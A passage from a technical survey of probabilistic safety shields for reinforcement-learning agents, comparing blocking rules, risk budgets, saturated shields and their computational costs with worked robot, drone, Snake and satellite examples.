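which is above the limit. The corridor passed on the assumption that the robot would then go slowly. When the robot reaches the corridor, the shield applies the full 10 per cent again and ignores the 1 per cent risk the robot has already taken. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield ignores past risk in this way to keep the computation manageable.

The excess is small here because the robot makes only two decisions. In general, a policy's total risk is the lowest achievable risk plus the extra risk its decisions add, averaged over all possible runs. For the fast robot this gives 0.0298 + 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.109. An additive margin of *κ* therefore limits the extra risk to *n* × *κ* over *n* decisions. With a margin of 0.03 and 100 decisions, this limit is 3, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the extra risk to at most 0.1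 would require a margin of 0.001, and the shield would then block almost every action except the safest.

The relative rule can fail even on a single decision. If the owner's limit is 4 per cent, the robot can meet it by taking the corridor and going slowly. With *δ* = 0.5 the shield also allows the yard, whose risk is 5 per cent. Once the robot is in the yard, it cannot bring the total risk back under the limit.

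*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways to handle a risky action such as going fast. The shield can allow it because a safe continuation exists, allow it only if the agent has taken few risks so far, or always forbid it. The article argues for the first. Counting past risks tends to make a shield conservative and hard to compute, and it restricts the agent because of dangers that have already passed without harm. Forbidding all such actions often leaves the agent with nothing it can do.

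Whether the limit should count past risk depends on its purpose. If it is meant to protect whoever is near the robot now, past risk is irrelevant, because a fast robot in the corridor is just as dangerous whether it began its run there or arrived later. If it is meant to cap the proportion of runs that end in a crash, past risk has to count.

One simple way to provide such a guarantee is to apply the threshold to the worst-case risks that Jansen and colleagues also consider. With a threshold of 0.10, the shield allows only the yard at Start, and the total risk cannot exceed 5 per cent. But it also forbids the safest route, taking the corridor slowly, because the robot might go fast there.

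### Why no shield can do everything

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both keep every run within the limit and never interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero.

The proof uses a model with five states: the entrance to a building, two rooms, success and a crash. A robot starts at the entrance, and its overall risk of crashing must not exceed 50 per cent. It enters the left or right room at random, with equal probability. In each room it can choose a safe action, which always succeeds, or a reckless one, which always ends in a crash.

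A robot that is reckless in only one room, left or right, crashes in half of its runs. This is within the limit, so the shield must not interfere. A robot that is reckless in both rooms always crashes, so the shield must prevent the reckless behavior in at least one of them.

Now suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the reckless action. The shield has no way to check whether the robot would have been careful in the right room, because the robot never goes there in this run. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a robot that is within the limit. If it allows the action, by the same reasoning it must also allow the reckless action in the right room. A robot that is reckless in both rooms then crashes every time. Adding a random step at the beginning adapts the example to any other limit.

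A probability limit covers everything the agent might do, but a shield observes only what the agent does in one run. Better computation cannot supply the missing information. The theorem therefore applies to shields that have no advance information about the policy. If the designer has a finished policy and a model, a model checker can compute the policy's total risk before it runs, which avoids the dilemma.

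### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues construct shields that fully satisfy one and a weaker version of the other.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that did not come up. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, and it allows a new action as long as

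Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Pr(*k*) × (*Q*(*s<sub>k</sub>*, *a<sub>k</sub>*) − *V*(*s<sub>k</sub>*)) ≤ *λ* − *V*(Start).

Here *λ* is the limit for the whole run, and the sum covers all the decisions so far, including the new one. Pr(*k*) is the probability of arriving at decision *k* along the path the agent actually took. If the total would exceed the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. In the robot example with a limit of 0.10, the robot can add at most 0.10 − 0.0298 = 0.0702 to the total. Taking the corridor adds nothing, since it is the safest choice, but going fast would then add 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0792, so the shield blocks it.

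This shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it can allow policies that exceed it. In the building with two rooms, the reckless action adds a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room, which is exactly the risk the robot is allowed. The shield therefore allows the action in both rooms, and the robot always crashes.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible wherever it was not observed. The agent gains credit by choosing actions that are safer than the worst ones available. At Start the worst choice, jumping, has a risk of 0.30, so with a limit of 0.10 the robot needs a credit of 0.20. Choosing the yard gives it 0.25, which is enough. Choosing the corridor gives it only 0.191, because the corridor's worst-case risk is 0.109. Going fast there adds no credit, so the shield blocks it. The robot can still choose the corridor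 because the shield always allows the safest action. The shield keeps every policy within the limit, but it interferes with many that were already within it. In the two-room building, it blocks the reckless action in both rooms.

A better shield for that building would allow the reckless action in one room and block it in the other. It would stay within the limit, but making it any more lenient would break the limit. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. A model usually has many of them. Here the designer could allow the reckless action only in the left room, only in the right room, or with a probability of up to 30 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but give no general algorithm for finding one.

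An approximate method builds the shield step by step. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of situations and choices. For each entry, it calculates the highest total risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If that risk is within the limit, the program adds the choice to the shield. The order matters because early additions use up some of the allowed risk, which may leave too little for later ones.

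The log may come from earlier runs, or the program may build the shield while the agent is working. In the second case, it must wait until a run ends before updating the shield. If it updated the shield during a run, it would allow the reckless action in whichever room the robot was in. Each updated shield would be within the limit on its own, but the robot would crash in every run.

### How the shields compare in practice

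Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four small models, each with three kinds of agent and three limits. The next table shows some results for an agent that delivers packages by drone and chooses actions based only on reward. The first figure in each pair is the probability of a crash, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The last column gives the number of checks per second in the smaller drone model, including simulation time.

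| Shield | Drone, limit 5% | Drone, limit 20% | Larger drone model, limit 20% | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% / 100% | 24.0% / 100% | 91.2% / 100% | – |
| Classical | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% | 2,700 |
| Relative | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% | 2,600 |
| Additive | 0.1% / 21.1% | 24.0% / 100% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 2,600 |
| Optimistic | 23.4% / 81.3% | 24.2% / 100% | 58.6% / 96.7% | 1,800 |
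| Pessimistic | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 20.7% | 0% / 16.0% | 2,300 |
| Built from a log | 5.0% / 25.9% | 20.0% / 65.6% | 20.0% / 74.3% | 1,600 |
| Built during operation | 4.9% / 25.4% | 16.0% / 53.8% | 19.7% / 73.3% | 700 |

The relative shield blocked exactly the same actions as the classical one. In all four models the agent can avoid the danger completely, so the lowest risk is zero and the relative rule blocks every action with any risk. This result depends on the test models as much as on the rule, and the rule would do better in a setting like PAC-MAN, where danger is often unavoidable.

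The additive shield tended to behave either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. In the larger drone model it did very well, leaving 91.5 per cent of choices unchanged while keeping the risk below the limit. But the rule does not guarantee this. In the smaller model, with the same limit, the agent crashed as often as it did without a shield.

The optimistic shield blocked very little. Its formula multiplies each extra risk by the probability of the path so far, and after a few random gusts of wind, any particular path is very improbable. If a path has a probability of one in a thousand, even a guaranteed crash at the end of it adds only 0.001 to the total. The same multiplication makes it nearly impossible to earn credit with the pessimistic shield, so that shield was no more lenient than the classical one.

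The shields built from logs used nearly all of the permitted risk, and they let the agent do much more at the 20 per cent limit. They need a lot of data. The shield in the table used a million recorded steps, although 40,000 were enough to come close to the best result in most of the tests. These shields also interfere with agents that are already careful enough. A more cautious drone agent crashed only 1.4 per cent of the time without a shield, yet with a limit of 5 per cent, the shield built from its log still changed about 15 per cent of its choices. The agent's own behaviour could never use up the permitted risk, so the shield probably intervened in situations missing from the log, where it allows only the safest actions.

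A shield that decides only by the current state needs less data than one that also considers the path, because one entry covers every visit to that state. It was sometimes at least as lenient, but for the drone agent with a 20 per cent limit it left only 23.9 per cent of choices unchanged, compared with 65.6 per cent for the version that also considers the path. All the shields were fast enough for many uses, with the slowest in the table making 700 checks per second. That shield needed about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield needed less than two.

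### Carrying a risk budget

A shield cannot solve the two-room example because it cannot determine what the agent would do in the other room. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by making the agent decide in advance how much risk it may take in each place.

Their method adds a number *q* to the state, which is the highest probability of an unsafe outcome that the agent may still incur from there on. At the start, *q* equals the limit for the whole run. With each action, the agent also assigns a new budget *q′*(*s′*) to every state *s′* that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

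1. The new budgets, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, add up to no more than the current one: Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *q′*(*s′*) ≤ *q*.
2. No state gets a smaller budget than the lowest risk achievable from it.

A crash has a risk of 1, so by the second condition its budget is always 1. If the robot at Start has a budget of 0.10 and takes the corridor, the 1 per cent chance of an immediate crash uses up 0.01. The budget in the corridor can then be at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. Going fast has a risk of 0.10, so the robot cannot go fast every time, but it may do so 88 per cent of the time and go slowly otherwise, since 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.0904. The robot can also use its budget at Start, for example by jumping in a quarter of its runs and taking the corridor slowly in the rest, for a total risk of 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.0298, or about 0.097.

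In the building with two rooms, the robot has a budget of 0.5 at the entrance. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but it cannot assign 1 to both. These budgets give the shield the information it lacked. The method is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the agent no longer acts as if the shield were absent. The agent has to choose budgets as well as actions, so the method cannot be added to a finished policy that does not choose budgets.

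Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget keeps the total risk within the limit. This holds during and after training, and over an unlimited horizon. They also prove that if the program knows the lowest achievable risks exactly, the best policy under the budget earns as much reward as any policy that respects the limit. If the program has only upper bounds on those risks, the reward approaches that optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

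The guarantee requires a model with a finite number of states, safety-relevant probabilities that are known and correct, and a limit that is achievable from the start. The program also needs upper bounds on the lowest achievable risks, because an underestimate would let the agent enter a state with less budget than it needs. In every state, at least one action must have an average bound over the next states that is no higher than that state's own bound. Otherwise the agent could have a budget that no action satisfies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider knowledge of the safety-relevant probabilities a strong assumption, though a common one for shields. The later method ProSh replaces the exact risks with learned estimates.

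The agent also has more to learn, because it must choose a budget for every possible next state. The experiments used models with between 81 and about 100,000 states, and limits from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every case, and it earned more reward than two standard methods that learn to respect a cost limit. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and the difference was largest in a task where the agent had to cross a field of lava with a 4 per cent chance of slipping at each step. The unshielded agent soon learned to go straight to the goal, while the shielded one had to find the longer way round.

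### Which rule to use

If the requirement limits risk over the whole run, the designer should use a rule built to enforce that kind of limit. A risk budget is the best choice when the agent is still to be trained and a reliable model exists, because it enforces the limit from the first run and lets the agent decide where to take risks. For a finished policy that nobody wants to retrain, a shield built from a log also enforces the limit, though it sometimes interferes unnecessarily. The pessimistic shield needs no log, but in the tests it gave the agent hardly more freedom than the classical shield.

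Many designers only need to block individual actions that are plainly too dangerous. For them, a fixed threshold is the easiest rule to set and explain, with the safest action as the fallback. They should not present the threshold as a limit on the proportion of runs that fail. After training, they can calculate that proportion by running a model checker on the policy and shield together, and tighten the threshold if the proportion is too high.

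The relative rule makes sense where danger is unavoidable and the agent has to keep moving, as in PAC-MAN. An additive margin compares actions better where the agent can often avoid risk completely. However, its effect can change abruptly with the setting, so it needs testing on the actual task.

Reweighting suits agents that learn from noisy sensors and can tolerate some accidents, such as agents in a simulator. It is unsuitable for preventing an action that must never happen. A designer who wants the advantages of reweighting in training can first block the worst actions with a threshold and then reweight the rest. At Start, a threshold of 0.10 removes the jump, and reweighting then divides the robot's choices almost equally between the corridor and the yard.

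## Where the cost comes from

Every blocking rule compares risks, and computing those risks can take far more work than applying the rule. The amount of work depends on the number of states, the number of actions, the length of the horizon, and the data behind each estimate. It is useful to consider these factors separately because a shield that easily handles a million states may still fail with ten thousand actions.

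### Why most papers report states

Papers on shields usually measure a problem's size by its number of states. Heck and colleagues timed their shields on four models with 15 to about 87,000 states. Computing the lowest achievable risks took less than a second for each model. The classical shield then made 2,700 checks per second in the smallest model and 2,200 in the largest, so the number of states hardly affected the speed of a single check. The shield built during operation slowed in proportion to the length of a run. The paper gives no timings for different numbers of actions.

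The number of states multiplies with each variable in the model, such as the position of PAC-MAN or of a ghost. Jansen and colleagues name the number of agents as the main reason their models become so large.

Continuous quantities cause the same problem. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) divides a continuous space into small cells and treats each cell as a state. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by four if the model has two variables, and by 64 if it has six. Krasowski and colleagues note that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a control-theory method for computing safe regions, becomes infeasible with more than four state variables.

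Most experiments involve only a few actions. PAC-MAN can move in at most four directions, and Reed and Lahijanian write that a system typically has far fewer actions than states. This holds when a single agent makes one simple choice at a time.

### Filling in the whole table

In each round, value iteration updates every action in every state, and each update adds up the risks of the states that may come next. The total work is therefore about

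states × actions × successors × horizon,

where "successors" is the number of states that one action may lead to.

Suppose a model has a million states, three successors per action and a horizon of ten steps. A robot can move in four directions or stay put, which gives it five moves. If a central controller moves eight robots at once, each action combines eight moves, so there are 5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625 possible actions. The figures in the table are for a computer that makes a billion updates per second and stores each risk in eight bytes.

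| | 5 actions | 390,625 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Computing time | 0.15 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| Size of the finished table | 40 megabytes | 3.1 terabytes |

The comparison keeps the number of states fixed to show the effect of the actions alone. But eight robots would have a million joint states only if each robot had five or six possible positions. On a floor with 100 squares, the eight robots would have 10<sup>16</sup> joint positions, and storing one number for each would take 80 petabytes.

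The number of successors can matter just as much. Reed and Lahijanian give the computation for value iteration as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is the worst case, where any action may lead to any state. With a million states and five actions, that is 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> updates per round, compared with 1.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> if each action has three successors. Successors also multiply when several robots move at once. If each of the eight robots had three possible outcomes, independent of the others, a joint move would have 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 possible outcomes.

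Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm looks for actions that could make the total risk too high, removes them and restarts value iteration. Each restart follows the removal of at least one action in at least one state, so the number of restarts cannot exceed the number of states times the number of actions. The algorithm's worst-case bound, which grows with the factorial of the number of actions, is therefore far too pessimistic. For 35 actions, the factorial is about 10<sup>40</sup>, but the algorithm finished in 273 seconds in their largest experiment, which had that many actions.

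### When actions multiply

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write that the work of computing a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues describe the work of listing the safe actions as proportional to the number of actions. Both are right, because an action dimension is one component of an action, such as one robot's move. If each robot has five possible moves, each additional robot multiplies the number of joint moves by five, and the work grows by the same factor.

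Experiments with several agents show how quickly this becomes a problem, but not how much of it is due to the actions, because adding agents also adds states. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), attempts to build a central shield for more than two agents failed on the grid maps tested. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also describes central shields as unable to scale. Suppose a grid map has 50 free squares and each agent has five possible moves. Going from two agents to four raises the number of joint positions from 2,500 to 6.25 million, a factor of 2,500, but the number of joint moves only from 25 to 625, a factor of 25.

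Reweighting shields face the same growth in computation. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the programs behind these shields become computationally demanding to solve as the state and action spaces grow. They give each agent its own shield, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of agents. For the eight robots, this would mean evaluating 8 × 5 = 40 individual moves instead of 390,625 joint ones.

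Reed and Lahijanian's largest experiment is a rare case in which the number of actions could grow while the states stay the same. A satellite can point at the sun, send data to the ground, slow down its reaction wheels or photograph one of 32 targets, which makes 35 actions. Its state consists of its battery power, wheel speed, three rates of rotation and angle to the sun, so another target would add an action without adding a state variable.

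The researchers generated 125,000 data points for each action, or about 4.4 million in total. Building a model with 51,450 states from these data took 17 hours, most of it spent predicting where each action could lead from each cell. Computing the shield took less than five minutes. At 125,000 data points per action, ten times as many actions would require almost 44 million, and building the model would take about a week if the time grew in proportion.

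The shield in this experiment looked only two steps ahead, with steps of one minute. In 1,000 simulated missions of ten orbits each, every shielded satellite survived and every unshielded one failed. When the requirement was to stay safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action. Reed and Lahijanian attribute this to the choice of state variables; for instance, the wheel speeds in the model do not include a direction. They suggest adding variables, which would increase the number of states.

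No published experiment seems to vary the number of actions while keeping everything else fixed. Jansen and colleagues varied the size of the maze and the number of ghosts, Heck and colleagues varied the model and the length of a run, and Chatterji and Acar varied the number of agents. Such an experiment would be easy to set up. For example, a robot in a fixed maze could choose among 5, 50 or 500 speeds, with the same positions and the same number of possible outcomes. With value iteration, computation time would almost certainly grow with the number of actions, because the program performs the same calculation once per action. The effect on the speed and accuracy of other methods is harder to predict.

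### Longer horizons

With a full table, computation time grows only in proportion to the horizon. Looking 20 steps ahead takes twice as long as looking 10 steps ahead, because value iteration stores each state's risk and reuses it in the next round.

A program that starts from the current state and explores every possible future separately searches a tree that branches at each action and again at each possible successor state. With 5 actions and 3 successors per action, every step multiplies the number of branches by 15. The tree has 15<sup>10</sup> (about 5.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>) leaves after 10 steps and 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after 20. For the eight robots, with 390,625 joint moves and 3 successors per move, a tree of only two steps has 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> leaves, more than twice as many as the ten-step tree for one robot.

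Practical programs reduce computation by merging branches that lead to the same state. Könighofer and colleagues measured the computation required in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a network of corridors. Their shield computes risks while the game is running and includes only the states that the snakes can reach within the horizon.

The researchers timed 200 of these computations for each horizon. Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, though much more slowly than in a naive tree, because a snake can choose a direction only at crossings and most steps therefore involve no decision.

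Snakes of length 10 and 15, by contrast, took almost the same time, even though a longer snake can bend in many more ways and so the full model has exponentially more states. Most of the additional states were out of reach within the horizon. For this kind of shield, the size of the full model matters less than how much of it the agent can reach within the horizon.

### The data behind each risk

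When no model is available, a program can estimate an action's risk by simulation. It takes the action, follows a fixed policy for all later decisions, and records whether the run ends in an unsafe state. The estimate is the proportion of *n* runs that end in an unsafe state.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an estimate is wrong. If *p* is the true risk and *p̂* the estimate, the probability of an error of at least *ε* is

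Pr(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*nε*²</sup>.

To be wrong at most a fraction *α* of the time, we set the right-hand side to *α* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(2/*α*) / (2*ε*²).

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95 per cent, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs.

With several actions, we usually want all the estimates to be right at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. For *K* actions, each estimate may therefore be wrong with a probability of only *α*/*K*, and the total number of runs becomes

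*K* × ln(2*K*/*α*) / (2*ε*²).

The next table gives the results, with the time they would take at 1,000 runs per second.

| Actions | Runs per action | Total runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 | 18,400 | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 26,500 | 132,000 | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | 64,500 | 645 million | 7 days |
| 390,625 | 82,800 | 32 billion | 1 year |

The number of runs per action grows only logarithmically with *K*. Almost all of the increase in total runs comes from repeating the estimate for every action. These figures cover only one state, and the agent needs new estimates each time it moves to another.

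In the robot example, the corridor has a risk of 0.0298 and the yard 0.05, so estimates within 0.01 of the truth are only just accurate enough to show which is safer. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 100 times as many runs. However, Hoeffding's inequality covers any risk between 0 and 1, so it gives more runs than necessary when the risk is small. If the risk is known to be around 3 per cent, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,100 runs for one action instead of 18,400.

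The correction for many actions is particularly important when a shield looks for the safest one. Suppose that 10,000 actions all have a true risk of 0.03 and the program tests each with 1,000 runs. Most estimates will be close to 0.03, but the lowest will probably be around 0.012 by chance. A shield that picks the action with the lowest estimate would then underestimate its risk by more than half. This error grows with the number of actions, even if none of them is safer.

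Learning a model instead of simulating each action sometimes avoids the need for data on every action. Jansen and colleagues needed data only on the ghosts and the other vehicles, because the player's moves always succeed in their model. Giving the player more moves would have required no extra data. In the satellite experiment, every action has uncertain effects, so each needed its own data.

The effect of a change therefore depends on how a program computes risk. The next table starts from 5 actions, 3 successors and 10 steps.

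| Change | Full table | Naive search tree | Simulation in one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many states | × 2 | no change | no change |
| Twice as many actions | × 2 | × 1,024 | × 2.3 |
| Twice as many steps | × 2 | × 5.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | up to × 2 |
| Half the error | – | – | × 4 |

### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor force can take any value within a range, so there is no list of actions to check. The simplest way to get one is to allow only certain values. But a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combined actions. With three settings per joint it has only 2,187, but its movements become very coarse. Krasowski and colleagues describe a driving study in which a shield with discrete actions reached its goals less often than one with continuous actions, possibly because it had only three actions. A list also leaves gaps, since an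 angle between two safe settings is not necessarily safe.

Krasowski and colleagues propose a way to restrict continuous actions without listing them, by shrinking the range of each component. Suppose a car can steer up to 30 degrees in either direction, but only angles up to 10 degrees are currently safe. The shield divides every proposed angle by three, so 15 degrees becomes 5. The agent can still propose any angle in its full range, and the resulting angle is always safe.

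This works only if the safe actions form a box around the centre of the full range. If an obstacle is straight ahead, the car may be safe only if it turns at least 10 degrees left or right. The method then fails because no interval centred on zero contains only safe angles. According to Krasowski and colleagues, no efficient general method exists for safe sets that differ greatly from a box. In their experiments, the method did well on a pendulum but gave mixed results for a flying robot.

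Another approach replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which requires solving an optimisation problem at each decision. If the problem is a quadratic program, the computation grows only polynomially with its size. Krasowski and colleagues sometimes failed to get a solution because of small numerical errors, so this approach needs a backup as well.

Computing exact risks is also harder. The recursion takes the minimum over all actions in every state, and with continuous actions, finding each minimum is a separate optimisation problem.

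### What each rule has to examine

When there are many actions, the amount of computation also depends on the blocking rule. The next table lists the risks each rule needs in the current state, and its last column gives the number of risks for the eight robots.

| Rule | Risks it needs | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, applied to a proposed action | the proposed action's | 1 |
| Fixed threshold, used to list the allowed actions | every action's | 390,625 |
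| Relative rule or additive margin | every action's, to find the lowest | 390,625 |
| Optimistic or pessimistic shield | every action's, to find the lowest or highest | 390,625 |
| Reweighting | those of all actions the policy might take | up to 390,625 |
| Fallback to the safest action | every action's, after a rejection | 390,625 |
| Fallback to a ready-made manoeuvre | none | 0 |

With a complete risk table, these differences hardly matter at run time. When the program builds the table, it can compare all the actions and store the lowest risk for each state, so even the relative rule needs only two numbers per decision. This is why Heck and colleagues measured similar speeds for the classical, relative and additive shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that works this way, computing the risk of every action in every state and giving the agent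 a list of allowed actions at each step.

The differences matter when the shield has to compute risks during operation. Checking only some of the actions could save time, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent with only a few verified actions to choose from cannot explore properly, and so may never find the best one.

Reweighting needs every action's risk to calculate the new probabilities, which the learning algorithm uses in training. To pick a single action, a shield can get the same probabilities with less computation. It draws an action from the policy, accepts it with a probability equal to its chance of being safe, and otherwise draws again. For the robot that chooses equally among the three actions at Start, this takes 1.14 draws on average.

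A shield that uses a threshold and falls back to the safest action makes few checks on average, but some decisions require far more than others. Suppose there are 10,000 actions and the shield rejects one proposal in a hundred. If it then searches all the actions for the safest, 99 decisions in 100 need one check and the other needs 10,000, for an average of about 101. The long search happens when the agent has proposed something dangerous and may have little time to react. The fallback in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same problem, because the shield must check every action to confirm that none passes the threshold. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that in complex situations with little time, a ready-made failsafe action is the only feasible option.

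### One action still involves all the later ones

Checking an action in the current state against a threshold requires only that action's risk, but computing the risk exactly may still involve many other actions. The risk of taking the corridor at Start is 0.0298 because the safest speed in the corridor has a risk of 0.02. To find the 0.02, the program has to compare going slowly with going fast. If the robot could choose among 1,000 speeds, the program would have to compare them all to compute the risk of that single action at Start.

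In a search tree, checking one proposed action therefore avoids searching only the branches for the other actions at the first step. With 5 actions, 3 successors and 10 steps, the number of leaves falls from about 5.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 3 × 15<sup>9</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. For the eight robots, looking one step ahead requires checking three outcomes of the proposed joint move, but looking two steps ahead requires checking about 3.5 million.

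The program must compare later actions because it calculates risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. If it instead calculates risk as if the agent will follow its current policy, and that policy always picks the same action in a given state, it has no later actions to compare. The tree then branches only on the three possible outcomes of each step and has 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 leaves, whether the robot has five actions or 390,625.

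## Making the full check cheaper

Several methods reduce the computation needed to check every action. Some shrink the model, some make the shield act less often, and others let many actions share one calculation. Each relies on an assumption about the setting, and the shield's guarantee depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Shrinking the model

Jansen and colleagues use six reductions. Two are already familiar: leaving the rewards out of the model and looking only ten steps ahead.

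They also calculate the risks for each state separately, using only the part of the model that can be reached from that state. This gives the same risk values, uses far less memory, and lets the computer work on many states at once. But the calculations for neighbouring states overlap, so the computer repeats some work.

A much larger saving comes from considering the adversaries one at a time. With four ghosts, the classic PAC-MAN maze has about 10<sup>12</sup> joint positions. With a single ghost it has only 250<sup>2</sup> = 62,500, so four separate models have 250,000 positions in total. If the risk of a collision is *q*<sub>1</sub> with one adversary and *q*<sub>2</sub> with another, the combined risk is

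1 − (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>) = *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> − *q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>.

Risks of 0.02 and 0.03, for example, combine to 0.0494.

Jansen and colleagues justify this formula by saying that a crash with one adversary is independent of a crash with another. That is true if the agent follows a fixed route. But each separate risk assumes that the agent does whatever best avoids that one adversary, and the best responses may conflict. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a narrow corridor and a vehicle approaches from each end. The robot could escape either vehicle by driving away from it, so both separate risks are zero and the formula gives a combined risk of zero, even though a collision is certain. The formula can therefore badly underestimate the risk when several adversaries close in together. This may have contributed to the encirclement of PAC-MAN,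 which Jansen and colleagues attribute to the short horizon.

The check can leave out adversaries too far away to meet the agent within the horizon. If everyone moves one square per turn, a ghost more than 20 squares away cannot meet PAC-MAN within ten turns, so leaving it out does not change the result. Finally, the shield can cover only the critical states, such as the eight warehouse crossings nearest the exit.

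| Reduction | What it saves | What it assumes | Effect on the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards in the model | States | Rewards do not affect the adversaries | None |
| Short horizon | States and rounds of calculation | Dangers appear within the horizon | Later dangers are missing |
| Each state separately | Memory | The shield never blocks the safest action | None |
| One adversary at a time | States | The same moves avoid all adversaries | May be far too low |
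| No distant adversaries | States | The model has the right speeds | None within the horizon |
| Critical states only | Decisions to check | The designer knows where the danger is | No figures elsewhere |

None of these reductions shortens the list of actions in a state. A robot with 10,000 possible moves still needs 10,000 risk figures at every crossing the shield covers.

### Calculating risks on the way

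Even a much smaller table contains many states that the agent never visits. While the agent travels towards its next decision, the online shield of Könighofer and colleagues calculates the risks for that decision only.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor and has no choices to make until it reaches the crossing at the far end. In the meantime, the shield works as follows:

1. It determines where the other agents might be when the robot arrives, and how likely each arrangement is.
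2. From each arrangement, it builds a small model of everything that could happen over the next *h* steps.
3. For each action available at the crossing, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision, averaged over the possible arrangements.
4. When the robot arrives, it blocks the actions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

The average in step 3 can hide a serious danger. An exit with a risk of 10 per cent might be safe in nine equally likely arrangements and lead to a certain collision in the tenth. Könighofer and colleagues therefore update the risks whenever another agent makes a choice on the way, if there is time. An update takes little computation because the program can reuse most of its earlier results. In their version of the game Snake, for instance, the shield rated both exits of a corridor as risky, then changed its ratings when the opponent turned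 into another corridor.

This method needs no large table and works on maps that change or were unknown in advance. It gives the same guarantee as a table with the same horizon.

With a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost a training game by colliding. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while a snake trained and tested without a shield won 54. Könighofer and colleagues then trained neural networks to play more aggressively by cutting off the opponent, and tested each one in 1,000 games with and without a shield.

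| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

With the shield on, snakes never lost by colliding, only when an opponent ate all its apples first. With the shield off, the snakes that had trained with one did worst, even when they had been penalized for blocked actions. A designer therefore cannot count on needing the shield's computation only during training.

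The time between decisions limits how far ahead the shield can check risk. Horizons close to 30 steps take too long to calculate for Snake but might suit a factory where each journey takes minutes. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that a complete table with such a horizon would take days to calculate, because the map has thousands of decision states.

The method sets no upper limit on how long a calculation may take. If the robot arrives before the calculation finishes, it needs something safe to do, such as waiting. But waiting may carry some risk too, as it does at the warehouse crossing. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the average journey takes longer than the average calculation.

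According to Könighofer and colleagues, online shielding would probably fail if every state required a decision, because there would be almost no time to calculate and the models would be much larger. A robot that chooses among four directions at every fifth step has 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 possible sequences of choices over 15 steps, while one that chooses at every step has 4<sup>15</sup>, or about a billion. A drone that adjusts its course ten times a second is like the second robot.

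### A shield for each agent

Giving each agent its own shield avoids checking joint moves, but makes it harder to guarantee that the whole group is safe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* presents a way to guarantee this.

Its main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives unpredictably, and each of the other nine decides every second whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. The gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. The nine cars have 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 joint actions, but each car has only three. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

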